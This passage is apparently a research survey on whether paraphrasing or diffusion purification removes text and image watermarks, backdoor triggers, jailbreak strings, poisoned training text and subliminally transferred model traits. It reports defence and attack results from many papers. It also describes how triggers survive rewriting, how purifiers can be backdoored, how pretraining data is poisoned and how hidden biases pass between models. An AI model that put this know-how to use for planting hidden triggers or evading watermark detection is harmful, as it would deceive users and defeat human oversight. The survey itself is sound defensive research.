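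In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If 0.73 had been the best possible result for one passage, two independent passages could have raised it to 0.96 at most, so part of the gain probably came from the classifier learning better from pairs. In a more modest result, paraphrase lowered another detector's performance by about 15 per cent, but it still did better on longer texts.

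Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document are not independent, and that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays per assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, but it then requires more samples. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that the two results are compatible. Sadasivan's shows what happens when the distance shrinks, and Chakraborty's shows how much evidence can make up for a small distance. Schnell adds that more text can't make the best possible detector worse, but may not reduce its error to zero.

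Both results treat human writing as a single source, but Schnell argues that no single source exists. In a 2023 test he describes, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent as AI-written. Collecting more essays from such a writer could make a false flag more likely, because each new essay would repeat the features that misled the detector.

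### Guarantees for limited changes

Watermark designers can still prove that a mark survives a limited amount of change. Such guarantees don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' result, because a long enough walk exceeds any fixed limit.

The simplest guarantee comes from counting green words. Unigram uses the same green list throughout, so replacing one word lowers the green count by at most one. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a 200-word text needs 75 green words to reach the threshold of 4. A text with 120 therefore stays detectable after any 45 replacements, even by someone who knows the list. If the previous word determines the list, one replacement can lower the count by two, so the guarantee covers only 22 replacements. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) proves a similar guarantee that also covers insertions and deletions. A full paraphrase usually changes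 far more than 45 words in 200.

*A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (2024) uses *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise while training the detector. In its usual form, the method tests many noisy copies of the input and takes the majority verdict. A small change to the input hardly affects the range of noisy copies, so it can't reverse a clear majority. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the detector finds the mark in 99 per cent of the copies, the verdict holds for any change that moves the input a distance of up to 2.3σ. The same property of noise that protects the mark here was used by Zhao and colleagues to show that small image marks disappear. The guarantee is limited because it measures changes as distances between lists of numbers, which don't translate directly into a number of words or a degree of paraphrase.

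Cryptographers have developed another approach, *pseudorandom codes*. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it when some bits arrive wrong. In a pseudorandom code, the bits also look random to anyone without the key. A language model uses random numbers to choose its tokens, and the software can derive those numbers from the code's bits. The detector later recovers what bits it can from the text and corrects the errors. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the marked text from the model's ordinary output, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

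Christ and Gunn (2024) introduced pseudorandom codes in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. Their text watermark survives cropping and the random replacement or deletion of a share of the tokens that stays constant as the text gets longer. But a paraphraser doesn't choose which words to change at random. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, extended the guarantee to any edits, including insertions, up to a constant share of the text's length. According to *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026), their version requires the model to have considerably more freedom in its choice of tokens.

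A constant share can be very small. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves a guarantee for models that write in single bits. If the output contains at least about 8α bits of randomness per bit written, the watermark tolerates edits to roughly an α⁷ share of the output. A single bit can't hold more than one bit of randomness, so α is at most about 1/8 and α⁷ is at most about one in two million. The formula omits constant factors, so this figure doesn't predict how a real system would perform. The detector's running time also grows as a power of the security level, with an exponent proportional to 1/α⁴, which is 4,096 when α = 1/8. The theorem shows that such a watermark can exist, but this version is far from practical use.

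For images, the newest guarantee holds against attackers who can query the detector. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) studies marks in the starting noise of a diffusion model. An earlier defence used the same secret transformation for every picture to hide the detector's boundary between marked and unmarked images. Lee and Chang showed that an attacker can work out this transformation by submitting a batch of queries. Their scheme adds a fresh transformation for each picture. They prove that no efficient removal method does noticeably better than random noise √2 (about 1.4) times as large as the change that method makes. The proof only compares removal methods with random noise, so experiments are still needed to measure how much noise the mark survives.

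### What the law asks of a mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The marking must be robust "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The article doesn't list the changes that a mark must survive or set a minimum detection rate.

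The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the transparency duties. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* dates the marking duty to 2 December. The later date may reflect a transition period that the Commission proposed in 2025 for systems already on the market.

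The Commission announced in a press release a code of practice with practical steps for meeting these duties. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Anthropic has signed it, as Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026).

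Article 50 requires much less than a strong watermark, so the theorem of Zhang and colleagues doesn't make the article impossible to obey. California's standard, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", is closer to requiring a strong watermark, but it applies only to images, video and audio, not text, and only as far as is technically feasible.

The EU rules may also make watermarks easier to remove. Lee and Chang expect the rules to help make publicly accessible detectors the norm, and people can use a public detector to check whether an attempt at removal has worked.

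A regulator could define "robust" more precisely by setting requirements in the same form as the proofs, such as a certain detection rate after edits to a given share of the words. But people can ask a model to reword a whole page, which can change most of the words while keeping the meaning, and the guarantees for text don't cover that much change. A regulator would have to rely on tests for such rewording, and repeat them as paraphrasing models improve.

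## Does purification or rewriting remove a backdoor trigger?

Paraphrase usually disables a trigger made of odd words, and purification usually disables a patch or faint pattern in an image. Triggers in sentence structure often survive an ordinary paraphrase, and a trigger that is a topic should survive any faithful paraphrase. Image purification did worse in later tests than in early ones, and the purifier can itself have a backdoor.

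### What a changed answer means

Suppose someone poisons the training data of a film-review classifier so that it labels any review containing a certain rare word "positive", even a damning one. If a paraphraser restates a damning review and drops the word, which added nothing to the meaning, the model labels it "negative". A clean review should get the same label before and after paraphrasing. A changed label therefore suggests that the model responded to a pattern, and an unchanged one suggests that it responded to the content.

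Both inferences can fail. A poisoned input gives a stable answer if the paraphraser happens to keep the trigger, and the answer to a clean input can change if the paraphrase damages the input's meaning. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), which finds and repaints suspicious regions of images, similarly warns that hiding a region may change the answer simply because the region showed something needed for classification. Clean inputs therefore have to go through the same process, as a control.

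### Words, style and sentence structure

*ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turns this test into a detector. GPT-3.5 paraphrases each input, and ParaFuzz flags the input if the suspect model's answer changes. The method needs some clean examples but no knowledge of the trigger.

Ordinary paraphrasing instructions worked poorly because GPT-3.5 often only replaced a few words with synonyms. Yan and colleagues therefore used a program to search for instructions that better separated poisoned examples from clean ones. To get poisoned examples for the search, they used a tool that finds words that can trigger a model's backdoor, even if those words differ from the ones the attacker chose.

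The table gives the share of poisoned inputs that each method caught. ONION, an older method, deletes words that make a sentence improbable.

| Trigger | ONION | Plain paraphrase | ParaFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, words or phrases (average of 24 models) | 76% | – | 88% |
| One rare word, planted by a stealthier method | 90% | – | 90% |
| Writing style, such as that of the Bible | 63% | 41–58% | 88% |
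| Sentence structure | 5.5% | 18–30% | 66% |

Deleting odd words works as well as paraphrasing against a trigger that is a single rare word, but it does almost nothing against a trigger in the sentence structure, because there is no odd word to delete. That trigger was a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause, as in "When the crew arrived, the bridge was closed." A paraphraser can replace every word of such a sentence and keep the order of its clauses. A mild paraphrase preserves the structure even though it isn't part of the meaning, just as it preserved the capitals in the loan summaries.

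Even the low figures for plain paraphrase probably overstate how well it works. The published precision implies that these paraphrases also flipped about 7 per cent of the clean news articles in the same test, so some of the flips among poisoned articles were probably ordinary damage from rewording. ParaFuzz flipped about 4 per cent of the clean articles, which is a good result when half of the inputs are poisoned, as in this test. If only one article in 1,000 were poisoned, only about one in 60 of the articles it flagged would contain the trigger.

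A paraphraser sometimes rewrites the trigger as if it were part of the text's meaning. One review praising some notebooks contained the meaningless trigger phrase "mostly fixer embodiment conscience", and GPT-3.5 produced "Nice little book, mostly for fixing your conscience."

An attacker could also use the paraphraser's own style as the trigger. Paraphrasing would then add the trigger to clean inputs instead of removing it from poisoned ones. Yan and colleagues point out that defenders could notice this, because the model's answers on clean inputs would keep changing to the one the attacker chose, and could then switch to a different paraphraser.

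The ParaFuzz tests used classifiers, where a changed label is easy to see. A chat model writes whole answers, so the tester has to decide how large a change counts. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) includes a paraphrase test for chat models, which translates the prompt into German and back and compares the answers. It also warns about a related test that deletes single words. Deleting key words from a harmful prompt can change the answer a great deal even when there is no trigger, because the prompt no longer gives the model a reason to refuse.

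Newer models are still vulnerable to triggers based on the form of a text. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), a sentence-structure trigger in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still worked 41 per cent of the time under an existing defence and 23 per cent under the paper's own. Neither defence used paraphrasing, so these figures show that the trigger is hard to remove, but not whether it would survive a paraphrase. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that an emotional tone can also act as a trigger while the request stays the same. A paraphraser that preserves tone would preserve that trigger.

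### Triggers in the topic

A backdoored assistant might recommend a product whenever someone asks about a certain company, or write faulty code whenever the task concerns a certain country. Because the trigger is part of the prompt's meaning, a faithful paraphrase preserves it, so the model gives the same biased or faulty answer to both versions and passes the test. Yan and colleagues did not test such triggers, but this result follows from the test's design, which treats any response to a prompt's meaning as legitimate.

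*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares triggers based on specific words with triggers based on meaning. It proposes that trigger words attract a disproportionate share of the model's attention, which makes them easier to find and suppress. A trigger topic may instead spread the signal across the whole prompt and more of the model's internal activity. These hypotheses concern removing the backdoor from the model, but they are consistent with the argument about paraphrase.

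A tester has to change the topic while keeping the task the same to expose a topic trigger, for example by asking the same question about several companies. Unlike a faithful paraphrase, this changes the prompt's meaning, so the correct answer may change too. A different answer is suspicious only if the facts about the companies don't explain it.

### Paraphrasing a prompt or rebuilding it from the reply

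Researchers have tried a similar defence against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The attacker looks for text that gets past the safety training of a finished model, without having planted anything in it.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase harmful requests that ended in a string of 20 nonsense tokens, computed to make a model comply. Vicuna, a small open model, complied with 79 per cent of the requests before paraphrasing and 5 per cent after, the same rate as for requests that never had the string. Guanaco, a second model, complied with 96 per cent before and 33 per cent after, compared with 31 per cent for requests that never had the string.

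For a third model, Alpaca, it fell only from 96 to 88 per cent. Alpaca complied with 95 per cent of the plain requests anyway, so the small drop doesn't show that the string survived paraphrasing. Removing a string that disables refusals can't make a model refuse requests it never learned to refuse.

Paraphrasing also lowered the models' performance on ordinary instructions by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. An attacker who knows the paraphraser completely can find an input that makes it reproduce a chosen string. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that attacks of late 2023 had limited success against simple defences such as paraphrase, but calls for testing these defences against attacks designed to get around them.

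*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposed a regenerative version. The model first answers the suspicious prompt. A second model sees only this answer and guesses the request that led to it, a step the paper calls backtranslation. The first model then receives the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

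The table shows how often each defence stopped a version of Vicuna with 13 billion parameters from fulfilling 50 harmful requests.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrased prompt | Rebuilt prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed nonsense string | 8% | 84% | 98% |
| Readable text found by an evolutionary search | 4% | 30% | 96% |
| Readable text written by another model | 8% | 80% | 94% |
| The same, adapted to the defence | 8% | 4% | 56% |

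Paraphrasing works best against nonsense strings, which a paraphraser is unlikely to keep. Readable jailbreaks often work through their meaning, so they can survive paraphrasing. In one example, the prompt wrapped a request for help with a theft in a story about a master criminal. The paraphrased prompt kept the story, and the model complied. When the prompt was rebuilt instead, only the request to steal remained, and the model refused.

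These success rates are generous, because a defence counted as failing only if the judging model gave the answer the maximum harm score. Rebuilding also leans towards refusal, since the second model must choose the most harmful request that fits the answer. Wang and colleagues skip guesses that fit the answer poorly, but rebuilding still lowered the average quality of Vicuna's answers to harmless prompts from 6.8 to 6.3 out of 10, while paraphrase lowered it to 6.7.

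They did not test backdoors. Rebuilding the prompt from the reply would probably remove a rare-word trigger, because the reply is unlikely to contain that word. It probably wouldn't remove a topic trigger such as a company, because a prompt rebuilt from a reply about the company would still be about that company.

### Purifying an image

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known purifier, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They designed it to remove *adversarial perturbations*, tiny pixel changes computed to make a trained classifier give a wrong answer. Other researchers later used the same process against backdoor triggers.

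DiffPure first mixes the picture *x* with random noise *ε*:

noisy picture = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε.

A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. The number α sets the amount of noise. If α is 1, the picture doesn't change, and if α is 0, none of it remains.

Nie and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. With the usual noise schedule, their setting corresponds to an α of about 0.9. That gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. The perturbation it was meant to drown out could change each value by at most 0.06, about a fifth as much.

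Too little noise leaves the pattern in place, and too much makes the diffusion model restore a different object. As the noise increased, accuracy fell steadily on clean pictures, while on perturbed pictures it rose and then fell. The best amount of noise was higher for attacks that slightly bent the shapes in a picture than for those that slightly changed pixel values.

Two theorems describe this trade-off. The first shows that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and perturbed images easier to tell apart. The second shows that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the size of the perturbation plus terms that grow with the noise. Neither theorem specifies how much noise is enough.

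### Why the early figures fell

The usual score is *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures the classifier labels correctly when an attacker has tailored the perturbation to the whole system, including the purifier. Nie and colleagues reported 70.6 per cent for one classifier, a record at the time for methods without extra training data.

To tailor a perturbation, the attacker must trace the calculation back through every denoising step to find how each pixel affects the final answer. This takes so much memory that Nie and colleagues used an approximation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a better approximation, which replaces the long denoising process with a shorter one. In their test, robust accuracy fell from 74 to 47 per cent for DiffPure and from 76 to 24 per cent for GDMP, another purifier. *ADBM* (2024) reported 41 to 46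 per cent for DiffPure in its own evaluation.

*TARO* (2026) reports 0 per cent for standard diffusion purification against a recent attack called DiffBreak, although a modified purifier held up much better. DiffBreak's changes aren't held to the same small limit per pixel, and they resemble the smooth variation of natural images, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them. The 0 per cent result therefore comes from a harder test and doesn't show that the earlier figures were wrong.

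Zhao and colleagues' theorem on small watermarks helps explain why purification is vulnerable. Across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the perturbation's total length can be about ten times the standard deviation of the noise, and the theorem provides no guarantee at that ratio.

Purification may not work mainly by removing the pattern. Nie and colleagues found that a version of their denoiser without random steps reached only 40 per cent robust accuracy, although its accuracy on clean pictures was slightly higher. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that most of the robustness comes from the randomness, because the attacker can't predict exactly what the purifier will do. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purifiers mostly smoothed or redirected perturbations and seldom restored the classifier's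 original response. So a correct label after purification doesn't prove that the pattern is gone.

These figures don't directly predict how well purification will work against backdoors. An attacker can compute a new perturbation for every picture, but has to choose a trigger before the model is trained. An attacker who expects purification could still choose a trigger that is likely to survive it.

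### Cleaning poisoned training images

*DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) purifies a data set before training to stop a backdoor from forming. An attacker has added a trigger to some of the images and, in most attacks, changed their labels to a target class.

1. They train a classifier on the poisoned data, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. A diffusion model adds noise to each image and removes it, five times in a row. They keep 50 versions from along the way.
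3. The classifier labels all 50. If the image is clean, the label should stay the same. If it is poisoned, the label should change from the target class to the true one once the trigger has gone.
4. They work out which class is the target from the number of suspicious images with each label and from how widely the labels of their versions vary.
5. They replace each poisoned image with a purified version and correct its label.

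The table gives averages over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Attack success is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class.

| Data set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.09% | 93.35% | 97.36% | 1.51% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.82% | 65.73% | 97.55% | 0.79% |

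The triggers included a small square, a faint second picture blended into the first, and a slight warping of the whole image. A diffusion model trained on clean pictures tends not to restore unnatural patterns like these. If the trigger were an ordinary object, such as a pair of sunglasses, a good purifier would probably restore it along with the face, just as a paraphraser keeps a text's topic.

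A purifier trained on faces also worked on CIFAR-10 images, which show animals and vehicles. Attack success stayed at or below 1.4 per cent, but accuracy fell to about 90 per cent. This suggests that much of the trigger's removal comes from the noise, while a diffusion model trained on similar images matters more for restoring the rest of the picture.

Results from 2026 vary with the task. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reduced attack success from 92.5 to 0.5 per cent in a model that handles images and text, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. It did about as well when the trigger was a patch of noise or covered the whole image.

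Purification is harder when a model must detect several objects in one scene. In *ODPure* (2026), corrupting the images lowered a detector's score on clean objects from 78 to 43 per cent, and reconstruction raised it only to 52. Attack success was still 30 per cent after reconstruction, compared with 34.5 per cent after corruption alone. The full method therefore corrupts and reconstructs each image in several ways and keeps the detections that are consistent across the versions.

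### When the purifier has a backdoor

A diffusion model makes images more like those it was trained on, so it can preserve a trigger that its training images contained. Zhou and colleagues trained one on images with the small-square trigger, then used it to clean a data set with the same trigger. Attacks on a classifier trained on the cleaned data succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time. The method had corrected the labels of 85 per cent of the poisoned images, but the remaining 700 or so were apparently enough to plant the backdoor. The same purifier worked well against four other triggers, so a good result on one trigger is weak evidence that a purifier will work on another.

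An attacker can also tamper with the purifier. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called DIFF2, in which a diffusion model purifies ordinary and adversarial pictures normally but fails on pictures with a secret trigger. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on purified pictures with the trigger by more than 80 per cent. A buyer who checked the purifier only on normal pictures would probably not notice the tampering.

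The risk is realistic because training a diffusion model is expensive and many people download one instead. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a way to check such a model by trying to reconstruct a trigger from its denoising behaviour and then examining what the model generates from that trigger. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people without a trustworthy source should train the purifier on data from many places, so that it is less likely to share a trigger with the data it cleans.

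## Do poison and hidden traits survive when training text is rewritten?

Rewriting training text removes most planted strings and odd layouts but leaves most false claims in place. It less reliably removes a bias that no single example expresses, since such a bias can survive a rewrite by another model. A rewriter with its own bias can also add one.

### Four kinds of poison in web text

Developers of language models sometimes have another model rewrite messy web pages into cleaner prose before training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects *poison*, text that an attacker plants in the hope that a model will train on it. They inserted each of four kinds of poison into 257 to 310 web documents, then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase every document in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time.

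| What the attacker planted | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than a rival | 65.3% |
| The same claim, still laid out as question and answer | 34.3% |
| A harmful answer to a harmful question | 70.0% |
| The nonsense string meant to trigger the harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Random Unicode characters | 1.2% |
| A word-for-word repetition of the text before a trigger | 1.0% |

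This comes close to measuring directly whether each signal depends on the text's meaning or its exact wording. Rewording usually preserves the claim that Citroen makes more comfortable cars than Renault because it is part of what the document says, but a paraphrase can drop random characters without changing the meaning. Paraphrasing a prompt affects triggers in much the same way, removing rare words but keeping the topic.

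The jailbreak documents contained both a trigger and a harmful answer. In at least 63 per cent of them, the rewrite dropped the trigger but kept the harmful answer. A model trained on the rewritten documents could hardly learn the trigger, but the harmful answers might still weaken its refusals in general.

Rewriting lost about a third of the claims, which suggests that the rewrites were unfaithful, not that the claims depended on their wording. For example, GPT-4o-mini may have left out praise for a brand to fit the encyclopaedic style.

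Graf and colleagues looked for the poison in the rewritten text but did not train a model on it. Another of their experiments suggests that the surviving claims could still do harm. They trained small models from scratch on web text in which one token in 1,000 came from such claims, which had not been rewritten. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the company that the claims favoured in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, up from 52.5 per cent without the poison. The shift was almost as large when the claims had no question-and-answer labels, so a rewrite that removes the labels probably wouldn't help much. Teaching the models to follow instructions removed most of the effect. The largest then preferred the company 54.0 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for a clean model.

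### Traits that no example expresses

Someone who reads the right document can see all of this poison. Subliminal learning is harder to deal with because the training text contains no visible sign of the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment, which Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a student model on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before.

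Cloud and colleagues also transmitted *misalignment*, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, through lists of numbers, even after removing numbers with negative associations.

Numbers such as 412 and 533 have no meaning related to owls, so the choice and arrangement of the numbers must carry the signal. In support of this, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers within the teacher's answers destroyed the signal, although every number was still there.

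### When the paraphraser is the source

Ordinary prose can be reworded while its meaning stays fixed. Gisler and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They started with 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes work. They had two teachers paraphrase the sentences: one told to love a particular animal, and a neutral one, which was the same model without that instruction.

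GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained words connected with the animal. A second, newer judge rejected only about 2 per cent of the paraphrases the first had accepted. Each student trained on 10,000 examples, then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times.

In a second version, the sentences disparaged the animal. A teacher told to love dolphins had to paraphrase statements that dolphins were vicious or ugly, without softening them. The table shows how much more often the student chose the animal than a student of the neutral teacher did.

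| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences disparaging the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

The student named dolphins 32 per cent of the time before training. After training on thousands of insults to dolphins worded by the neutral teacher, it named them 34 per cent of the time. With the same insults worded by the dolphin-loving teacher, the figure was about 52 per cent, so the frequent mentions of dolphins in the training text can't explain the increase.

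Softened insults probably can't explain it either. A manual check of the paraphrases flagged by the second judge found seven softened or reversed statements about dolphins, or 0.3 per cent of the accepted sample, and two about eagles. If such leaks carried the preference, the effect should also differ between sentences about microscopes and sentences about the animal itself, but it was about the same size for both. However, Gisler and colleagues can't completely rule out subtle differences in meaning, and no people checked the paraphrases for faithfulness.

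The results for elephants and wolves are weaker than their statistical significance suggests. The tests measure how consistent the answers are across questions, not how much the result would change with newly generated data and another training run. In experiments with number lists, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the random seed used to generate the data made a large difference.

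In this experiment, the paraphrase creates the signal, because the dolphin-loving teacher's choice of words depends on the preference that the student acquires. This violates the assumption behind the argument from survival, that a transformation's random choices are unrelated to the signal. Anyone who rewrites a dataset to clean it, or trains a student on paraphrased reasoning to find out what is hidden in the reasoning, therefore has to consider what the paraphraser might add.

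### A bias that survives another model's rewriting

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden bias survived even when a neutral paraphraser rewrote the training text. Their teacher models, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, answered ordinary questions and requests while favouring one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. Filters removed answers that referred to the target. The researchers then trained four student models on the remaining answers and asked each one roughly 50 variants of a question such as "Name your favourite country".

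To test paraphrase as a defence, they had GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer in the Gemma-3 datasets. The table shows how often the student named the target. In each pair, the first figure is for the original answers with a random tenth removed, and the second is for the paraphrased answers.

| Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 44% | 80% → 60% | 33% → 8% | 50% → 44% |
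| GPT-4.1 mini | 66% → 32% | 78% → 24% | 59% → 22% | 36% → 52% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 58% → 46% | 98% → 70% | 18% → 8% | 48% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 64% → 40% | 72% → 46% | 35% → 27% | 32% → 22% |

On average, paraphrasing lowered the rate at which students named the target from 56 to 36 per cent. The rate was 0.25 per cent for students trained on a neutral teacher's answers, so about two-thirds of the effect remained after paraphrasing.

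The average is much more reliable than the individual cells, each of which comes from one training run. OLMo-2 named Stalin in 2 per cent of its answers after training on the full dataset, and in 35 per cent after training on the same data with a random tenth removed. Results can evidently vary a lot between runs, which may explain the one case where paraphrase seems to have strengthened the bias.

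### What was left after the rewrite?

Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations in early training that link subtle patterns of wording and framing to a target. A teacher that favours the United Kingdom might choose slightly different examples or a different tone, and another model could have learned to connect those choices with the UK, even if no single answer mentioned it.

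Several results fit this explanation. The bias passed between models from different developers, so it can't depend entirely on the quirks of one model. It was also stronger when the requests were open-ended. In one test with 5,000 examples, a student named the target in more than half of its answers when the teacher had answered open-ended requests, but in less than 20 per cent when the requests left moderate freedom. One would expect this from the limit that Motwani and colleagues proved for hidden messages.

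The paraphrase test is weaker evidence for associations of meaning than it looks, because the answers were extremely short. In one example, the teacher answered a question about the author of *Jane Eyre* with "Charlotte Bronte", and the paraphrase was "By Charlotte Bronte". This hardly changes the form, so whatever the form carried could survive too. When asked what people forget when they plan a party, the teacher listed ice, bin liners and extension cords. The paraphraser replaced the British expression "bin liners" with "trash bags" but kept the choice of items.

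The drop of about a third is equally hard to interpret, because some of the bias may have been in expressions like "bin liners", or the paraphraser may have damaged some of the content. Rewriting a larger set of answers at several strengths, and checking them for lost content, would separate these possibilities better. Draganov and colleagues say that which features carry the bias is an open question.

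### Why rewording sometimes breaks the transfer

In 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning is fragile. According to Gisler and colleagues, transmission weakened when the student's task prompt was a reworded version of the teacher's. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that a bias can survive when every answer is rewritten, because that experiment changed the answers rather than the prompt.

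| Experiment | What changed | Who did the rewording | Effect on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Order of the numbers | Nobody | Disappeared |
| Schrodi and colleagues | The task prompt | The researchers | Weakened |
| Gisler and colleagues | Neutral or hostile sentences | The biased teacher | Up to 19 points gained |
| Draganov and colleagues | The biased teacher's answers | A neutral model | About two-thirds survived |

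Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to *divergence tokens*, which occur at the few points in a list of numbers where a teacher that loves cats and one that loves owls would write different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that training only on these tokens preserved the transfer, while leaving them out weakened it. The same paper measured how much more probable each token was under a biased instruction than under neutral ones. In an average sequence, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for about 70 per cent of the total.

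Which tokens diverge depends on the text before them. Rewording a prompt changes what the student would have predicted at each point, so a token that differed from the student's prediction under the old prompt may match it under the new one. This would explain the fragility, although it is an inference from the mechanism.

Nief and colleagues found a similar dependence on context when they tested the student. One model, trained with a standard opening instruction in every prompt, gave "wolf" in 50 per cent of its answers to questions with the same instruction, but only 13 per cent with no opening instruction. Its rate before training was 9 per cent.

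### A direction inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can transmit a fondness for cats at all. As a language model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers which, added to the activations, pushes the model's behaviour in a certain direction. The paper compares two such vectors:

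v(teacher) = average of [activations with the cat instruction − activations with a neutral instruction]

v(student) = average of [activations after training − activations before training]

If the student learns to behave as though it were being steered the way the instruction steers the teacher, the two vectors should point in the same direction. Their directions became more similar as training went on. For students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the similarity stayed near 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

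When Blank and colleagues cancelled the vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher still had the cat instruction. When they gave a model the vector without the instruction, students trained on its numbers did acquire the preference. In a trained student, undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much of the effect but not all of it.

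Steering a model has some effects that make sense to any reader, such as more mentions of cats, and some side effects that depend on how that model stores concepts, such as slightly higher odds for certain numbers. Filtering removes the effects that readers could notice but leaves the side effects. A student model built on the same model can reproduce these most easily by shifting in the same internal direction, which also strengthens its preference for cats.

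Blank and colleagues repeated the paraphrase experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. Paraphrases by a teacher model that preferred tigers transmitted that preference, and a single vector again accounted for much of the effect. On this view, the dolphin-preferring teacher's choice of synonyms transmits its preference in the same way as the owl-preferring teacher's choice of numbers.

The account may also explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. In one model, steering towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never changed the answers about favourite animals, and none of these preferences passed to a student model. Something similar could explain the weak results for owls, elephants and wolves in GPT-4.1 nano.

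### What needs a shared base model

Traits generally transfer through number lists only when the teacher and student are built on the same model. Draganov and colleagues report that the effect Cloud and colleagues found almost disappeared when a Qwen model trained on numbers from a GPT model. Similarly, Blank and colleagues found that steering an OLMo model towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model had written under the influence of the same trait.

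Faithful paraphrases probably have the same limitation. The content is fixed in advance, so the teacher's preference can affect only the wording, much of which may be specific to the model. But Gisler and colleagues used only one model, so they could not test this.

Phantom Transfer doesn't need a shared model. The Gemma-3 student had the same base model as the teacher, yet its bias was no stronger than the GPT-4.1 student's, and paraphrase reduced the bias by the same proportion in both. If much of the signal had been in wording that affected only Gemma-3, the Gemma-3 student should have had a stronger bias at first and lost a larger share of it to paraphrase. The important difference from the other experiments is probably that the teacher determined the content of the text as well as its wording.

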